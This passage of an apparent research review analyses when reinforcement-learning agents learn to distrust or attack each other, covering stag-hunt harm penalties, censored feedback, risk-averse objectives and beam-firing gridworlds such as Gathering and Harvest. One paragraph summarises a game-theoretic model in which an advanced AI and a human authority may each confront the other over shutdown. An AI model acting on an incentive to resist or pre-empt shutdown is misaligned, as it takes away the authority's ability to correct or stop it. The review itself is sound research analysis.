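A stag hunt is closer to the question, because each agent has its own reward and the loss falls on the one that trusted its partner. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) has the cleanest variation of a harm penalty in this literature, because it varies only S, setting it to −5, −20, −50 or −100 while keeping R = 4, T = 3 and P = 1.

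They first prove an upper bound on how often policy-gradient learners reach mutual stag. Write R − T = ε(P − S), where ε is between 0 and 1, and draw both agents' starting probabilities of hunting stag evenly from 0 to 1. The chance of reaching mutual stag is then at most

(2ε + ε²) / (1 + 2ε + ε²)

The proof uses the slope given above. An agent's probability of hunting stag rises at first only if its partner's probability exceeds 1/(1 + ε), or 1 − q*. The bound is the chance that at least one of the two starting probabilities exceeds this threshold.

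This makes the bound loose. If one agent starts above the line and the other below, their probabilities move towards each other, and with small steps the pair reaches mutual stag only if the average of their starting values is above the line. For the four games here, the chance of that is 2q*², listed in the last column below.

| S | ε | q* | Upper bound from the theorem | Chance with exact, very small steps |
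|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1/6 | 14.3% | 26.5% | 4.1% |
| −20 | 1/21 | 4.5% | 8.9% | 0.4% |
| −50 | 1/51 | 1.9% | 3.8% | 0.07% |
| −100 | 1/101 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.02% |

Tang and colleagues then trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. They ran 10 random seeds for each value of S. Agents rarely reached mutual stag, and the probability of doing so fell significantly as S became more negative. This matches the direction of the theorem, but ten seeds are too few to test its numbers. Each run counts for ten percentage points, so the experiment could not distinguish a true rate of 3.8% from one of 2.0%, or either from zero. Neural-network policies also usually start near even odds, not at values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even odds lie on the hare side of the line in all four games, so a pair that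 reached mutual stag from there probably did so because of noise in the updates.

In a second version, the agents played ten rounds with S = −50 and could see what both had done in the previous round. This might have let them build up trust, but they hunted hare in every round and earned 20 points between them out of a possible 80. Agents that had trained with S, T and P all set to 0 averaged almost 75 when placed in the same game. The policy network could represent cooperation well enough, then, and the training rewards were what kept agents from learning it. (Training on altered payoffs is also the remedy that Tang and colleagues propose.)

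Their grid game Escalation allows a similar comparison. Two agents earn 1 point each whenever they step onto a lit square together, after which a neighbouring square lights up. If one steps off the path, the other loses 0.9 points for every step they had taken together. Ordinary policy-gradient training did not find the cooperative strategy, but when the designers removed the penalty and changed nothing else, it found the strategy with the highest possible payoff. This is not very surprising, because without the penalty an agent has no reason to avoid the lit square.

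### What an agent that strikes cannot learn

An agent's own choices determine which outcomes it observes, which is called censored feedback. If it strikes and disables its partner, it doesn't observe whether the partner would have attacked, so its estimated value of holding back stays the same as it was after the last bad outcome.

Suppose striking always earns 1 point, and holding back earns 3 if the partner is harmless and −L if it attacks. The partner attacks once in 200 encounters. With L = 200, holding back earns about 2 points on average and is the better action. A Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 has met only harmless behaviour so far, so its estimate for holding back is 3. One hit lowers the estimate to 3 + 0.1 × (−200 − 3) = −17.3, and the agent begins to strike.

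The estimate can recover only when exploration makes the agent hold back, and it needs 22 harmless encounters to rise above 1 again. If the agent explores one time in ten and then picks between the two actions at random, it holds back once in 20 encounters, so recovery takes about 440 encounters. The next hit arrives roughly 210 encounters after that, so the agent spends about two thirds of its time striking a partner it would do better to leave alone. With L = 20, the same hit lowers the estimate to 0.7, and two harmless encounters raise it above 1 again.

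These figures depend heavily on the learning rate. At 0.01, the 200-point penalty lowers the estimate only to 0.97, and two harmless encounters again repair it. A large penalty therefore has the most lasting effect when the agent learns quickly and explores little.

Economists and psychologists call this general pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) uses the effect to explain why people and organisations seem averse to risk and resistant to change. Repeating what has worked is enough to produce this behaviour, even without a preference for safety. An agent trained to maximise expected reward could therefore look as cautious as one trained on a risk-averse objective.

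Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the effect to learners that still try an action but sample it less often once it looks worse. Overestimates get corrected because the agent keeps choosing the action, while underestimates last longer because the agent chooses it less. Retreating censors feedback much as striking does. However, an agent that retreats may still see whether its partner fires, which could help a learner that models other agents, whereas a strike that disables the partner also removes that evidence.

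No known reinforcement learning experiment isolates this effect for first strikes, but some projects have encountered a similar one. In *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023), an agent that attacks simulated computer networks lost 1 point for every invalid action. Many ways of using its "connect" action were invalid, so it stopped connecting, kept to actions that were always valid, and scored 0. The designers trained later agents without the penalty. That penalty was for the agent's own mistakes, not for being harmed, and it suppressed an attack. With censored feedback, an agent learns nothing more about actions it has stopped trying, so it can get stuck with whatever action it falls back on, whether or not that action is an attack.

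*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes an agent that expected heavy damage to friendly units even from many actions that attacked enemies. Yet its final policy seemed to attack friendly units only when there was no other option. The researchers traced the error to SARSA, a variant of Q-learning that values each action as if the agent will keep exploring. The estimates therefore included damage from random mistakes that the finished agent would not make, a result the paper calls "paranoia". A harm penalty could distort estimates in the same way if an exploring agent wanders into its partner's line of fire.

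Censoring is less complete when an agent generalises between situations. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), language models learned when to abandon a default tool and try another. In one training run, the model never tried the second tool for one of nine rules, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned a general habit from the other eight. Similarly, an agent that had met some harmless partners might spare others it had never tested. It might also extend a habit of striking to partners that had never harmed it.

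### The penalty that reaches the learner

Algorithms often learn from rewards that differ from those the designer wrote into the environment. Multiplying every reward by the same constant is a fairly harmless change. In the ten-round stag hunt, Tang and colleagues multiplied rewards by 0.1, which turned −50 into −5 and 4 into 0.4. The ratio of fear to the gain from cooperation stayed the same, and so did q*. Scaling still changes the size of each update, though, and they warn that it can significantly affect training stability.

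Clipping is different. Since the early deep Q-learning agents for Atari games, many programs have cut off any reward outside the range from −1 to 1. In the stag hunt above, payoffs of 4, 3 and 1 would all become 1, and every negative S would become −1. The agent would then gain nothing from cooperating and still lose by being let down, so q* would be 0 even for the mildest penalty. If the program scales the rewards first and then clips them, clipping works the other way and puts a ceiling on the penalty:

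| S in the game | q* with original or scaled rewards | q* with rewards × 0.1, then clipped to ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| −20 | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| −50 | 1.9% | 8.3% |
| −100 | 1.0% | 8.3% |

An experiment with these settings would find no difference between penalties of 20 and 100 because the learner would receive the same penalty in both cases.

Many programs also normalise rewards, for instance by dividing them by the standard deviation of recent returns. Suppose an agent earns 4 in nine out of ten encounters and −100 in the other. The standard deviation is about 31, so the 1-point advantage of stag over hare shrinks to about 0.03. The ranking of actions stays the same if all their rewards are divided by the same number, but the agent may learn about ordinary rewards very slowly.

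Gradient clipping limits the size of each update rather than the reward. It doesn't change the direction of any single update, but it can reverse the overall result. Suppose S = −100 and nine updates come from encounters in which the partner hunted stag, each with a slope of +1, while a tenth comes from a betrayal with a slope of −101. The total is −92, and the agent learns to hunt hare. If the program limits every update to 0.5, as Tang and colleagues' did, the total is +4 and the agent learns to hunt stag. This reversal happens only if rare betrayals get their own updates. Tang and colleagues used large batches, which mix betrayals with ordinary encounters, so the average already has the right sign before clipping.

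### When the safe action would be a strike

In all of these games, the safe action is a form of withdrawal. The agent that hunts hare goes off alone, and the agent that hunts stag suffers because it needed help, not because anyone attacked it. The experiments are therefore evidence that agents learn to distrust each other, but only indirect evidence that they learn to attack.

In a matrix game, "hare" and "strike" are only labels. The learner receives numbers, so renaming "hare" as "strike" without changing the payoffs would not change the result of training. Strikes in a simulated world may not have these payoffs, however. Hunting hare guarantees at least 1 point, which a strike may not, and where leaving is safer, the same learning process should teach the agent to leave.

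Still, random behaviour early in training could make striking first worthwhile before any agent is hostile. The agents in Gathering initially fired on about one step in eight. In the earlier example with R − t = 2, an averted harm of 0.5 and no return fire from harmless partners, q* falls below one eighth once the penalty exceeds 28. If every random shot counts as an attack, a penalty above 28 would favour striking partners that were only exploring. Those partners would stop firing once exploration declined, but censored feedback could lead agents to keep striking them.

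The closest thing to a test in Tang and colleagues' paper suggests that penalties for being harmed make agents attack each other less. They trained two agents in a simplified version of Agar.io, an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. In one setting, agents lost a point for each unit of mass they lost, and in the other, losing mass carried no penalty. Across the three training methods that used the game's own rewards, agents ate each other 0.24 to 0.30 times per episode with the penalty and 0.38 to 0.41 times without it. With the penalty, they also caught other cells while near each other much more often, 0.5 to 1.9 times per episode compared with less than 0.04.

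Agents with an explicit harm penalty attacked less than agents without one. But a cell can eat another only if it is at least 1.2 times as large, so an agent can't eat a cell that is about to eat it. The attacks were therefore almost certainly predatory. The count also includes only successful attacks, so it could have fallen because potential victims kept further away.

No known learning experiment from 2025 or 2026 makes a strike the safe action in a stag hunt, though theorists have written about such games. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) considers a human authority that can trust an advanced AI system or try to shut it down before it causes trouble. In one stable outcome neither side attacks, and in another both do. The model treats the system's incentive to confront as fixed, although the paper notes that expecting a shutdown could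 increase it. An experiment with two learners would have to capture this feedback between each side's expectations.

In *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026), an agent that meets another can strike, collaborate or do neither. It wants to survive as long as possible and can't be sure that no other agents are nearby. In one example, the agent it meets is a known aggressor, and over a short horizon striking gives 2.63 expected steps of survival, compared with 1.91 for doing neither. Striking is guaranteed to remain better than doing neither only if the chance that an unseen agent intervenes is at most 44.5%, and this limit falls to 3.9% over 200 later steps. An unseen agent might punish the attacker or deal with the aggressor itself. Two-player matrix games leave out these bystanders, so even a strike version of the stag hunt could overstate how much an agent gains by attacking first in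 a crowded environment.

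## Experiments with risk-averse agents

The agents described so far learn from average reward. A risk-averse objective gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would, so each hit counts for more even though the harm penalty L stays the same. Experiments on risk aversion are therefore a rough substitute for experiments on larger harm penalties. The match is imperfect because a risk-averse agent favours the action with the mildest bad outcomes, which may not be a strike.

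### Two ways of weighting bad outcomes

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst outcomes, for instance the worst 20%. It discards everything outside that tail, and Liu and Fang (2023), in *Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games*, warn that this can lead to bad decisions. The entropic measure uses every outcome but gives bad ones exponentially more weight. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, define it as a loss. Written as a value, it is

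V = −(1/τ) ln E[e^(−τX)]

where X is the reward, E means the average, and τ is the degree of risk aversion. With τ near 0, V is close to the average reward. With a very large τ, it is close to the worst possible reward.

One example is a stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = −5, in which the partner attacks one time in ten.

| | Partner holds back (90%) | Partner attacks (10%) | Average | CVaR, worst 20% | Entropic value, τ = 0.5 |
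|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | −5 | 3.1 | −0.5 | −0.59 |
| Strike | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.68 |

Holding back is better on average, but striking is better by either risk measure. Attacks make up half of the worst 20% of outcomes, so the CVaR agent chooses as if the partner attacked half the time. Its strike threshold is 2.9%, a fifth of the 14.3% threshold for an agent trained on average reward. In this game, risk aversion therefore lowers the threshold as much as reducing the victim's payoff, S, to −33 would for an agent trained on average reward.

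Gonzales and colleagues explain that the entropic measure also amounts to pessimism about the partner. The agent scores each action as if the partner behaved worse than it really does, then adds back a correction that grows with the exaggeration. In the example, the agent scores holding back as if the partner attacked 91% of the time instead of the actual 10%, then adds back 3.6 points to correct for that gap.

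When every reward is multiplied by 0.1, the CVaR agent still prefers to strike, but the entropic agent with the same τ prefers to hold back again (0.289, against 0.279 for striking). A designer who scales down rewards for stability could therefore unintentionally remove much of an entropic agent's risk aversion.

Risk aversion may discourage a strike that can miss or draw return fire. The same three actions compare as follows on the exposed map from the earlier retreat example, with L = 20.

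| | Chance of being hit | Average | CVaR, worst 50% | CVaR, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 37.5% | −6 | −15 | −20 |
| Strike | 25% | −4.5 | −9.75 | −19.6 |
| Retreat | 30% | −5 | −11 | −19 |

On this map, striking is best on average and also for an agent that counts only the worst half of outcomes. An agent that counts only the worst fifth should retreat. All the outcomes it counts are hits whichever action it takes, so it gains nothing when striking cuts the chance of a hit from 30% to 25%, but it still earns a point for leaving. Raising the penalty L doesn't have the same effect, since striking has the best average at any penalty above 10. Extreme risk aversion can therefore discourage a strike that makes a hit less likely but doesn't rule it out.

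### How risk aversion moves the cooperation threshold

Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, study how the accidental defections of an exploring partner make learners lose cooperation they have already found. In their stag hunt, hunting hare pays r_h whatever the partner does, while hunting stag pays r_c with the partner's help and r_s without it. Stag pays at least as well on average if the partner hunts stag with a probability of at least

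p* = (r_h − r_s) / (r_c − r_s)

which is 1 − q*. With payoffs of 5, 2 and −5, p* is 0.7.

Their central claim is that risk aversion over rewards raises this threshold, so cooperation needs a more reliable partner. They use entropic value-at-risk, a close relative of the entropic measure, and approximate it by the average reward minus β times the standard deviation. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, the reward for stag has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)) × (r_c − r_s). The reward for hare doesn't vary. Setting the two values equal gives

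p = p* + β√(p(1 − p))

With β = 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.87. The paper's printed formula gives only 0.72 because it divides the shift by the payoff spread, r_c − r_s. The spread should not appear in the formula, since it multiplies both sides of the equation and cancels.

The mistake in the printed formula matters for harm penalties because they widen the spread of payoffs. If r_s falls to −95, a risk-neutral agent should hunt stag as long as its partner defects no more than 3% of the time. Risk aversion lowers this limit only to 2.9% under the printed formula, but to 0.3% under the corrected one. A severe penalty and risk aversion therefore compound each other, which a reader using the printed formula would miss.

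The direction of the result doesn't depend on the approximation. Hunting hare gives a fixed reward, so any measure that penalizes uncertain rewards lowers the value of hunting stag but not the value of hunting hare. The result doesn't necessarily apply to a strike, because the outcome of a strike is usually uncertain too.

The cautious agent in this game harms its partner without attacking. If it switches to hare while the partner still hunts stag, the partner gets −5 instead of 5.

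### Damping the updates instead

Ganguly and colleagues propose leaving the rewards alone and shrinking some of the learning steps. The agent keeps a running estimate, p̂, of how often its partner hunts stag. After hunting stag itself, it multiplies the update by

1 / [1 + βp̂(1 − p̂)]

The factor is smallest when the partner is equally likely to choose either action, where it equals 0.8 for β = 1. Updates after the agent hunts hare stay at full size because the partner cannot affect that reward.

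They claim that this lowers the threshold to about p* − βp*(1 − p*)/(r_c − r_s). Two of their three worked examples don't match the formula. For payoffs of 5, 2 and −5, it gives 0.68, not the 0.58 printed in the paper, and for payoffs of 4, 2 and −1, it gives 0.55, not 0.45. The threshold therefore falls by 0.02 rather than 0.12 in the first game, and by 0.05 rather than 0.15 in the second.

Even the smaller improvement depends on the baseline, the reward level above which the agent treats an outcome as good. At p*, stag and hare give the same average reward. If the baseline is the agent's current average reward, it also equals that amount, and damping slows learning without moving the threshold. Their algorithm uses the mean of past rewards, which may differ from the current average. If an agent in the first game has been averaging 4 points, damping weakens the effect of bad results from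 stag, and the threshold falls to about 0.66. If it has been averaging 0, damping weakens the effect of good results instead, and the threshold rises to about 0.74.

The method mostly makes agents slower to change their behavior. This could keep them cooperating through a short run of accidents, as Ganguly and colleagues want, but it could also delay their return to cooperation after a long run of betrayals.

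Their main experiment trained agents for 3,000 episodes with PPO, with and without the change. The opponent drew a new random strategy at every step. Damped agents (β = 1) settled on stag, while ordinary PPO agents hunted it about 63% of the time. Agents with β = −1, which amplifies the updates after stag, settled on hare. Because the opponent never learned, the experiment can't show whether damping stops two learners from making each other distrustful. Stag also may not have been the better choice. If the opponent's strategies averaged even odds, as random draws of this kind should, hunting stag would earn an average of 0 and hunting hare would earn 2, given payoffs of 5, 2 and −5.

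The paper labels risk attitudes inconsistently, which makes the results harder to interpret. In the theory, a positive β means risk aversion and damps the updates. In the main experiment, the paper calls β = 1 "risk-seeking", though it still damps the updates. An appendix compares further agents over 200 episodes and calls β = 1 and β = 2 "risk-averse". When 40% of the partner's behaviour was noise, these risk-averse agents hunted stag only about half the time, compared with over 90% for risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents. This result supports the central claim if the risk aversion applied to rewards, but counts against the remedy if it applied to updates. The paper presents it as support for the claim, but the labels allow either reading.

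### What cautious agents do on a grid

Gonzales and colleagues tested the entropic measure in a stag hunt on a 9 × 9 grid. Two agents moved around for 75 steps, picked up stag or hare tokens, and met to exchange them for rewards. Hare tokens lay near the starting points and stag tokens lay in the corners. Each agent received 4 points if both had stags and 2 if both had hares. If their tokens differed, the agent with the stag received 0 and the other received 2.

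In self-play, the most risk-averse pairs settled on hare, with team returns near 20, and the least risk-averse settled on stag, with returns near 60. This fits the prediction that risk aversion makes agents give up cooperation that depends on trust. But p* is exactly 0.5 with these payoffs, so neither outcome is risk-dominant and even slight risk aversion could lead agents to choose hare. The experiment also used a single random seed and an algorithm that computes an equilibrium for both agents from estimated payoffs. It therefore shows which equilibrium agents reach at a given risk setting, but not how independent learners come to distrust each other.

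This paper also reverses the meaning of its risk parameter, τ. In the theory, a high τ means strong risk aversion, but in the discussion of the experiment, a low τ does. The experimental labels are probably right. Agents with a low τ chose hare, while agents with a high τ moved towards stag, as did risk-neutral agents in the same test. If a low τ meant near-neutrality, the low-τ agents should have behaved like the risk-neutral ones.

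If its partner brings a stag, the cautious agent still earns 2 points and the partner earns nothing. Both agents soon respawn and can try again.

*A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems* (Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues, 2022) uses the variance of rewards instead. Each agent maximises its average reward minus γ times the variance that the other agent's choices cause. Agents take every action with at least a small probability, so they have to allow for mistakes. The pair is in a "risk-averse equilibrium" when neither agent can do better by this standard.

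The experiment used a 5 × 5 grid where a stag walks towards the nearest player. Players gain 5 points each for catching the stag together, lose 2 for meeting it alone, and gain 2 from a plant. The training method builds a population of policies by training each new one against a mixture of the earlier ones.

| Average count | Slumbers and colleagues' risk-averse agents | Agents trained towards an ordinary equilibrium |
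|---|---|---|
| Stags caught | 0.48 | 28.11 |
| Plants gathered | 19.87 | 1.09 |
| Times gored | 5.65 | 4.42 |

The risk-averse agents gathered plants and gave up most of the available reward, yet the stag gored them slightly more often. Results varied enough across the five seeds that this difference may be due to chance, but caution gave them little protection. The stag kept chasing them, and an agent that met it alone took the penalty, so lower variance in reward did not necessarily mean less harm.

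Slumbers and colleagues then paired the two populations. The ordinary agents kept hunting while their risk-averse partners gathered plants, and the stag caught the hunters many times. The risk-averse agents stayed safe, but their caution shifted the danger to their partners, even though they never attacked anyone and the −2 penalty came from the stag.

The same objective produces a more considerate kind of caution in a simplified driving game. Two cars heading in opposite directions are stuck behind tractors. Each gets 5 points if both stay in lane and −50 if both overtake. If only one overtakes, it gets 20 and the other gets 0. This is a game of chicken, where the aggressive action is also the risky one. Against a driver who overtakes by mistake 1% of the time, overtaking averages 19.3 points, compared with about 5 for staying in lane, but has a far higher variance. Slumbers and colleagues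 calculate that an agent should stay in lane once γ exceeds about 0.32.

In the full driving simulation, risk-averse agents followed the slow traffic until the oncoming lane was clear, which also protected the other driver. They crashed in an average of 5.5 out of 50 test episodes and reached their destination in 46, while the best alternative crashed in 38.5 and reached it in 11.5. The risk-averse agents also had the highest average reward, 4.36 compared with 1.60 for the next best method. This suggests that the other methods hadn't found good policies even for maximizing average reward, so risk aversion may not entirely explain the fall in crashes.

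Risk aversion led agents to defect in the stag hunts and to hold back from overtaking in the driving environment. In both cases, they avoided the action that exposed them to the other agent's behaviour, which was hunting stag in the first and overtaking in the second. A first strike that reliably disables its target resembles hunting hare because it limits that exposure, while a strike that provokes retaliation is more like overtaking. None of these environments lets an agent disable a partner that might attack, so they don't show which pattern such an agent would learn.

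### When partners are erratic

There is a good case for risk aversion when partners make dangerous mistakes, because an average can hide a rare disaster among many ordinary successes, as in the overtaking game. Ganguly and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, treating a partner's temporary exploration as permanent hostility. Which mistake is worse depends largely on whether the partner will become more reliable. Caution is sensible if a car will always swerve now and then, but it can lock in a bad outcome if the partner is erratic only during early training.

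Gonzales and colleagues tested trained agents with partners that sometimes repeated a fixed action, such as moving in one direction. In the stag hunt, the most risk-averse agents kept most of their return as these errors increased, while stag hunters lost much of theirs. However, the researchers measured each score as a share of what the same pair earned with no errors, so keeping a larger share doesn't necessarily mean the cautious agents did better. For example, a pair that earns 60 points without errors can lose two thirds and still match a cautious pair that keeps all of its 20.

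Their other test, in Overcooked, gives stronger support. Two agents share a small kitchen and have to cook and deliver soup without blocking each other. Returns in self-play were fairly similar across risk settings, so the risk-averse agents didn't start out much worse. When partners repeated a fixed action 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return, while risk-neutral and less risk-averse agents kept less than 40%. Risk aversion seems to have made agents here less dependent on one partner's habits, and there was no sign that it hurt the partner.

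The same agents also did well beside partners trained by another method, often earning two to three times as much as the partner. This comparison is weaker because both agents receive the same reward for a delivery, so the gap must come from the extra rewards for steps such as placing onions in the pot. It shows which agent did more of the rewarded steps, which doesn't necessarily make the team more productive.

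### Rewarding risk during training

If risk aversion makes agents give up on cooperation, encouraging risk early in training might help them learn to cooperate. Liu and Fang's agents learn the whole distribution of returns for each action, not only the average. When choosing actions, they add a bonus that gives more weight to the best outcomes but leaves the environment's rewards unchanged. The bonus shrinks as training continues, so the finished agent chooses mainly by average return.

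In a ten-round stag hunt, agents earned 2 points each for hunting stag together and 1 for hunting hare, but lost 10 for hunting stag alone. A risk-neutral agent should hunt stag only if its partner does so at least 92% of the time. Liu and Fang's agents nevertheless learned to cooperate in every round, across five random seeds, and did the same in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Removing the bonus in two grid games slowed learning and made the results worse.

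However, Liu and Fang's success can't be explained simply by their agents being more willing to risk losses. Another risk-seeking method, which applied the same weighting of outcomes differently, failed to find cooperation in either repeated game. Replacing Liu and Fang's weighting with CVaR over the best outcomes also gave worse results in the grid games.

Ganguly and colleagues also classify the approach in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Runyu Zhang and colleagues, 2025) as optimistic. They argue that such methods are good at discovering cooperation but lose it when a partner remains unpredictable. Their experiments compare damping only with ordinary PPO and amplified updates, so they don't test that criticism directly.

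Trusting agents also need a way to handle hostile partners. Liu and Fang trained their agents to predict the other agent's actions and let them keep learning from those predictions after training. Without this addition, an agent that met a constant defector in the ten-round stag hunt kept cooperating and lost 100 points. With it, the agent averaged 0.65, close to the −1 it would get from one betrayal followed by nine rounds of hare. The addition helped much less in a grid game where a monster attacks agents that meet it alone, reducing the average loss against a defector only from 15 points to 12.

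An agent can adapt this way only if it survives its first mistake. In the repeated stag hunt, a betrayed agent loses 10 points and can choose again in the next round. If the first hit removes an agent from play, an agent that waits for proof of hostility may get it too late to respond.

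## Gridworld experiments where agents can knock each other out

Most of the evidence on when learning agents start to attack comes from gridworlds where agents can disable each other with a beam, something none of the risk-aversion experiments allow. In most of these gridworlds, the harm penalty is implicit.

### Gathering

Leibo and colleagues used Gathering to study how conflict develops between two self-interested learners. An agent earns 1 point for collecting an apple, which grows back after a set number of steps. Each agent sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

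The experiment varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a player was out of the game after two hits. Slower regrowth makes apples scarce, and longer removal makes losing a fight worse. Leibo and colleagues trained agents for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes, and compared how often the agents fired the beam while both were in play. Agents fired often when apples were scarce or removal was long, and less when apples were plentiful or removal was short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose.

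Leibo and colleagues estimated R, T, S and P from play to find out what kind of dilemma the agents faced. They treated policies trained with plentiful apples and short removal as cooperators, and policies trained with scarce apples and long removal as defectors. They paired these policies in every combination and repeated the episodes until the average scores settled. When the scores formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, with both greed and fear positive.

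Leibo and colleagues explain positive fear by noting that two aggressive agents take turns knocking each other out, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets that time. Much of the measured fear may therefore be the value of apples gained by striking back rather than of avoiding a hit, so positive fear may not show that agents strike to protect themselves.

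Preemption would be easier to detect in a version of Gathering whose payoffs form a stag hunt, because in a prisoner's dilemma an agent does better by striking no matter what its partner does.

### Longer removal strengthens both motives

Agents attacked more when a hit removed its target for longer, but this does not by itself answer the question about harm penalties, because longer removal both penalizes the target and benefits the attacker. A simple model shows how closely these two effects are tied. In the model, one agent can pick at most 0.5 apples per step, and two agents share equally whatever grows.

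| Apples growing per step | Each agent picks when both play | An agent alone picks | Victim's loss, 20 steps out | Attacker's gain, 20 steps | Victim's loss, 100 steps out | Attacker's gain, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (scarce) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 (plentiful) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Raising the removal time from 20 to 100 steps multiplies the loss from being hit and the gain from hitting another agent by the same factor. Agents should fire more whether they do it to protect themselves or to rob others, so we can't tell from the removal-time result which they were doing.

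Scarcity is more informative because it moves the victim's loss and the attacker's gain in opposite directions. When apples are plentiful, the victim loses the most, since it would have been picking at full speed, and the attacker gains nothing. Agents fired less in these conditions, the opposite of what we would expect if the size of the victim's loss drove them to fire. Leibo and colleagues say that in the richest settings, apples grow back faster than an agent can collect them, which leaves no motive to attack.

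This is fairly good evidence that the attacks in Gathering were mainly predatory, but it doesn't rule out preemption, because where nobody gains by attacking, an agent also has little reason to expect an attack. Some danger remained even at the end of training, when exploration made each agent fire at random about once in 80 steps, but random shots would seldom hit the same player twice. The chance of attack may have been so small that, even with a large loss at stake, the agents stayed below the strike threshold.

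An experiment could separate the two motives by stopping a removed player's share of the apples from growing. The victim would lose as much as before, but the attacker would gain nothing. No known study has done this or otherwise varied removal time while keeping the attacker's gain fixed.

Beam counts also include shots that aren't first strikes. Knocking out a player takes two hits, so every successful attack includes at least one follow-up shot, and some shots are aimed at nobody. In one of Fanti's survival games, agents learned to spare their opponents. They seemed to attack constantly when no opponent was in range and almost stopped when one was, so they would have looked highly aggressive on a raw count.

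Agents can have different reasons for firing, even when their shots hit. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) gave agents preferences for certain neighbours in a social network and trained them in a related apple game called Harvest. Some agents fired often to protect their group's apples, to their own detriment, while others fired out of self-interest.

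Recording who shot first would only partly explain why a Gathering agent fired, because the agent has no memory of earlier steps and its policy depends on what it currently sees. If a partner fired five steps ago and nothing on the screen shows it, the agent has to treat that partner the same as one that has never fired. An observer would call the agent's next shot retaliation in the first case and a first strike in the second, although the agent chose it in the same way.

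### Patience, stored experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues also varied the learners while keeping the rules of the game the same, and did this again in a second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves hunt a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger for a joint capture than for a lone one. The wolves cannot attack each other, so defection means hunting alone. Pairs hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or when a partner could share the reward from further away. Some wolves found each other first and then hunted, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

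In both games, more patient agents, with γ closer to 1, defected more. For Gathering, Leibo and colleagues suggest that this is because attacking takes time now and brings more apples later. That explanation fits predation, but the loss from being knocked out also comes later. With γ = 0.99, a steady income is worth 22 times one step's income over 25 steps and 63 times over 100 steps. With γ = 0.9, the figures are 9.3 and 10, so lengthening removal from 25 to 100 steps raises both the victim's loss and the attacker's gain by only about 8%. A designer who tested removal times with these less patient agents could easily conclude that the size of the loss made no difference.

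Storing more experience, by contrast, made the agents attack less. The agents learned from a store of recent steps, which by default held 100,000 steps, or 100 episodes. They attacked less when it held a million. Leibo and colleagues suggest that more experience of the other player improves evasion more than aiming. If so, agents that knew their partner better responded to the danger by withdrawing, as the earlier calculation predicts when escape is easy.

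Beam use alone can't confirm this explanation. A store of 1,000 episodes also contains older behaviour, from when the partner was exploring more, and an agent that learns from outdated behaviour may adapt more slowly. Measuring how often agents left a partner's line of fire would help decide between the two explanations.

Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but less inclined to hunt alone in Wolfpack. In both games, agents shifted toward the behavior that takes more skill. Hitting a moving target in Gathering is difficult, while picking apples hardly depends on the other player, and cooperating in Wolfpack is harder than hunting alone.

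The default networks had two hidden layers of only 32 units, and an agent that rarely fires may simply be a poor shot. In a test of harm penalties, a larger penalty might therefore have no effect on such agents but still change the behavior of a more capable learner. This can't be predicted from payoffs alone, because a larger network can have opposite effects on behavior in the two games even when both have the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

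### Twelve agents sharing an orchard

Agents can also cause scarcity themselves. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) placed groups of learners in the game now usually called Harvest. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. A spot with more than four apples nearby has a 10% chance of regrowing on each step, compared with 1% for a spot with one or two. A spot with none nearby stays empty for the rest of the episode. One hit from the beam removes a player from the game for 25 steps, and neither player gains or loses points directly.

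The agents went through three phases, while the rules and the removal time stayed the same. For about the first 900 episodes, apples were plentiful and the agents quickly learned not to use the beam. Then they became so good at harvesting that they stripped the orchard. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random. From about episode 1,500, agents began to knock each other out when apples were very scarce, and later they did so even when apples were more and more plentiful. The orchard recovered because fewer players were harvesting at any time. *Gossip Agents* (2026) therefore attributes sustainability in Harvest to excluding competitors rather than to restraint.

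The first phase provides evidence about accidental fire, because exploring agents were hitting each other from the start. Apples were plentiful, so an agent that was out of play missed many of them, yet the agents stopped firing. The threshold formula would predict this, because a first strike averts little harm in a crowd. In Gathering, knocking out the only other player makes an agent completely safe for a while. With eleven other equally dangerous players, knocking out one removes only about 9% of the danger for 25 steps, though the reduction is larger if the target is the only player close enough to fire. Being knocked out also meant a modest loss of at most 25 apples, so this phase provides little evidence about severe penalties.

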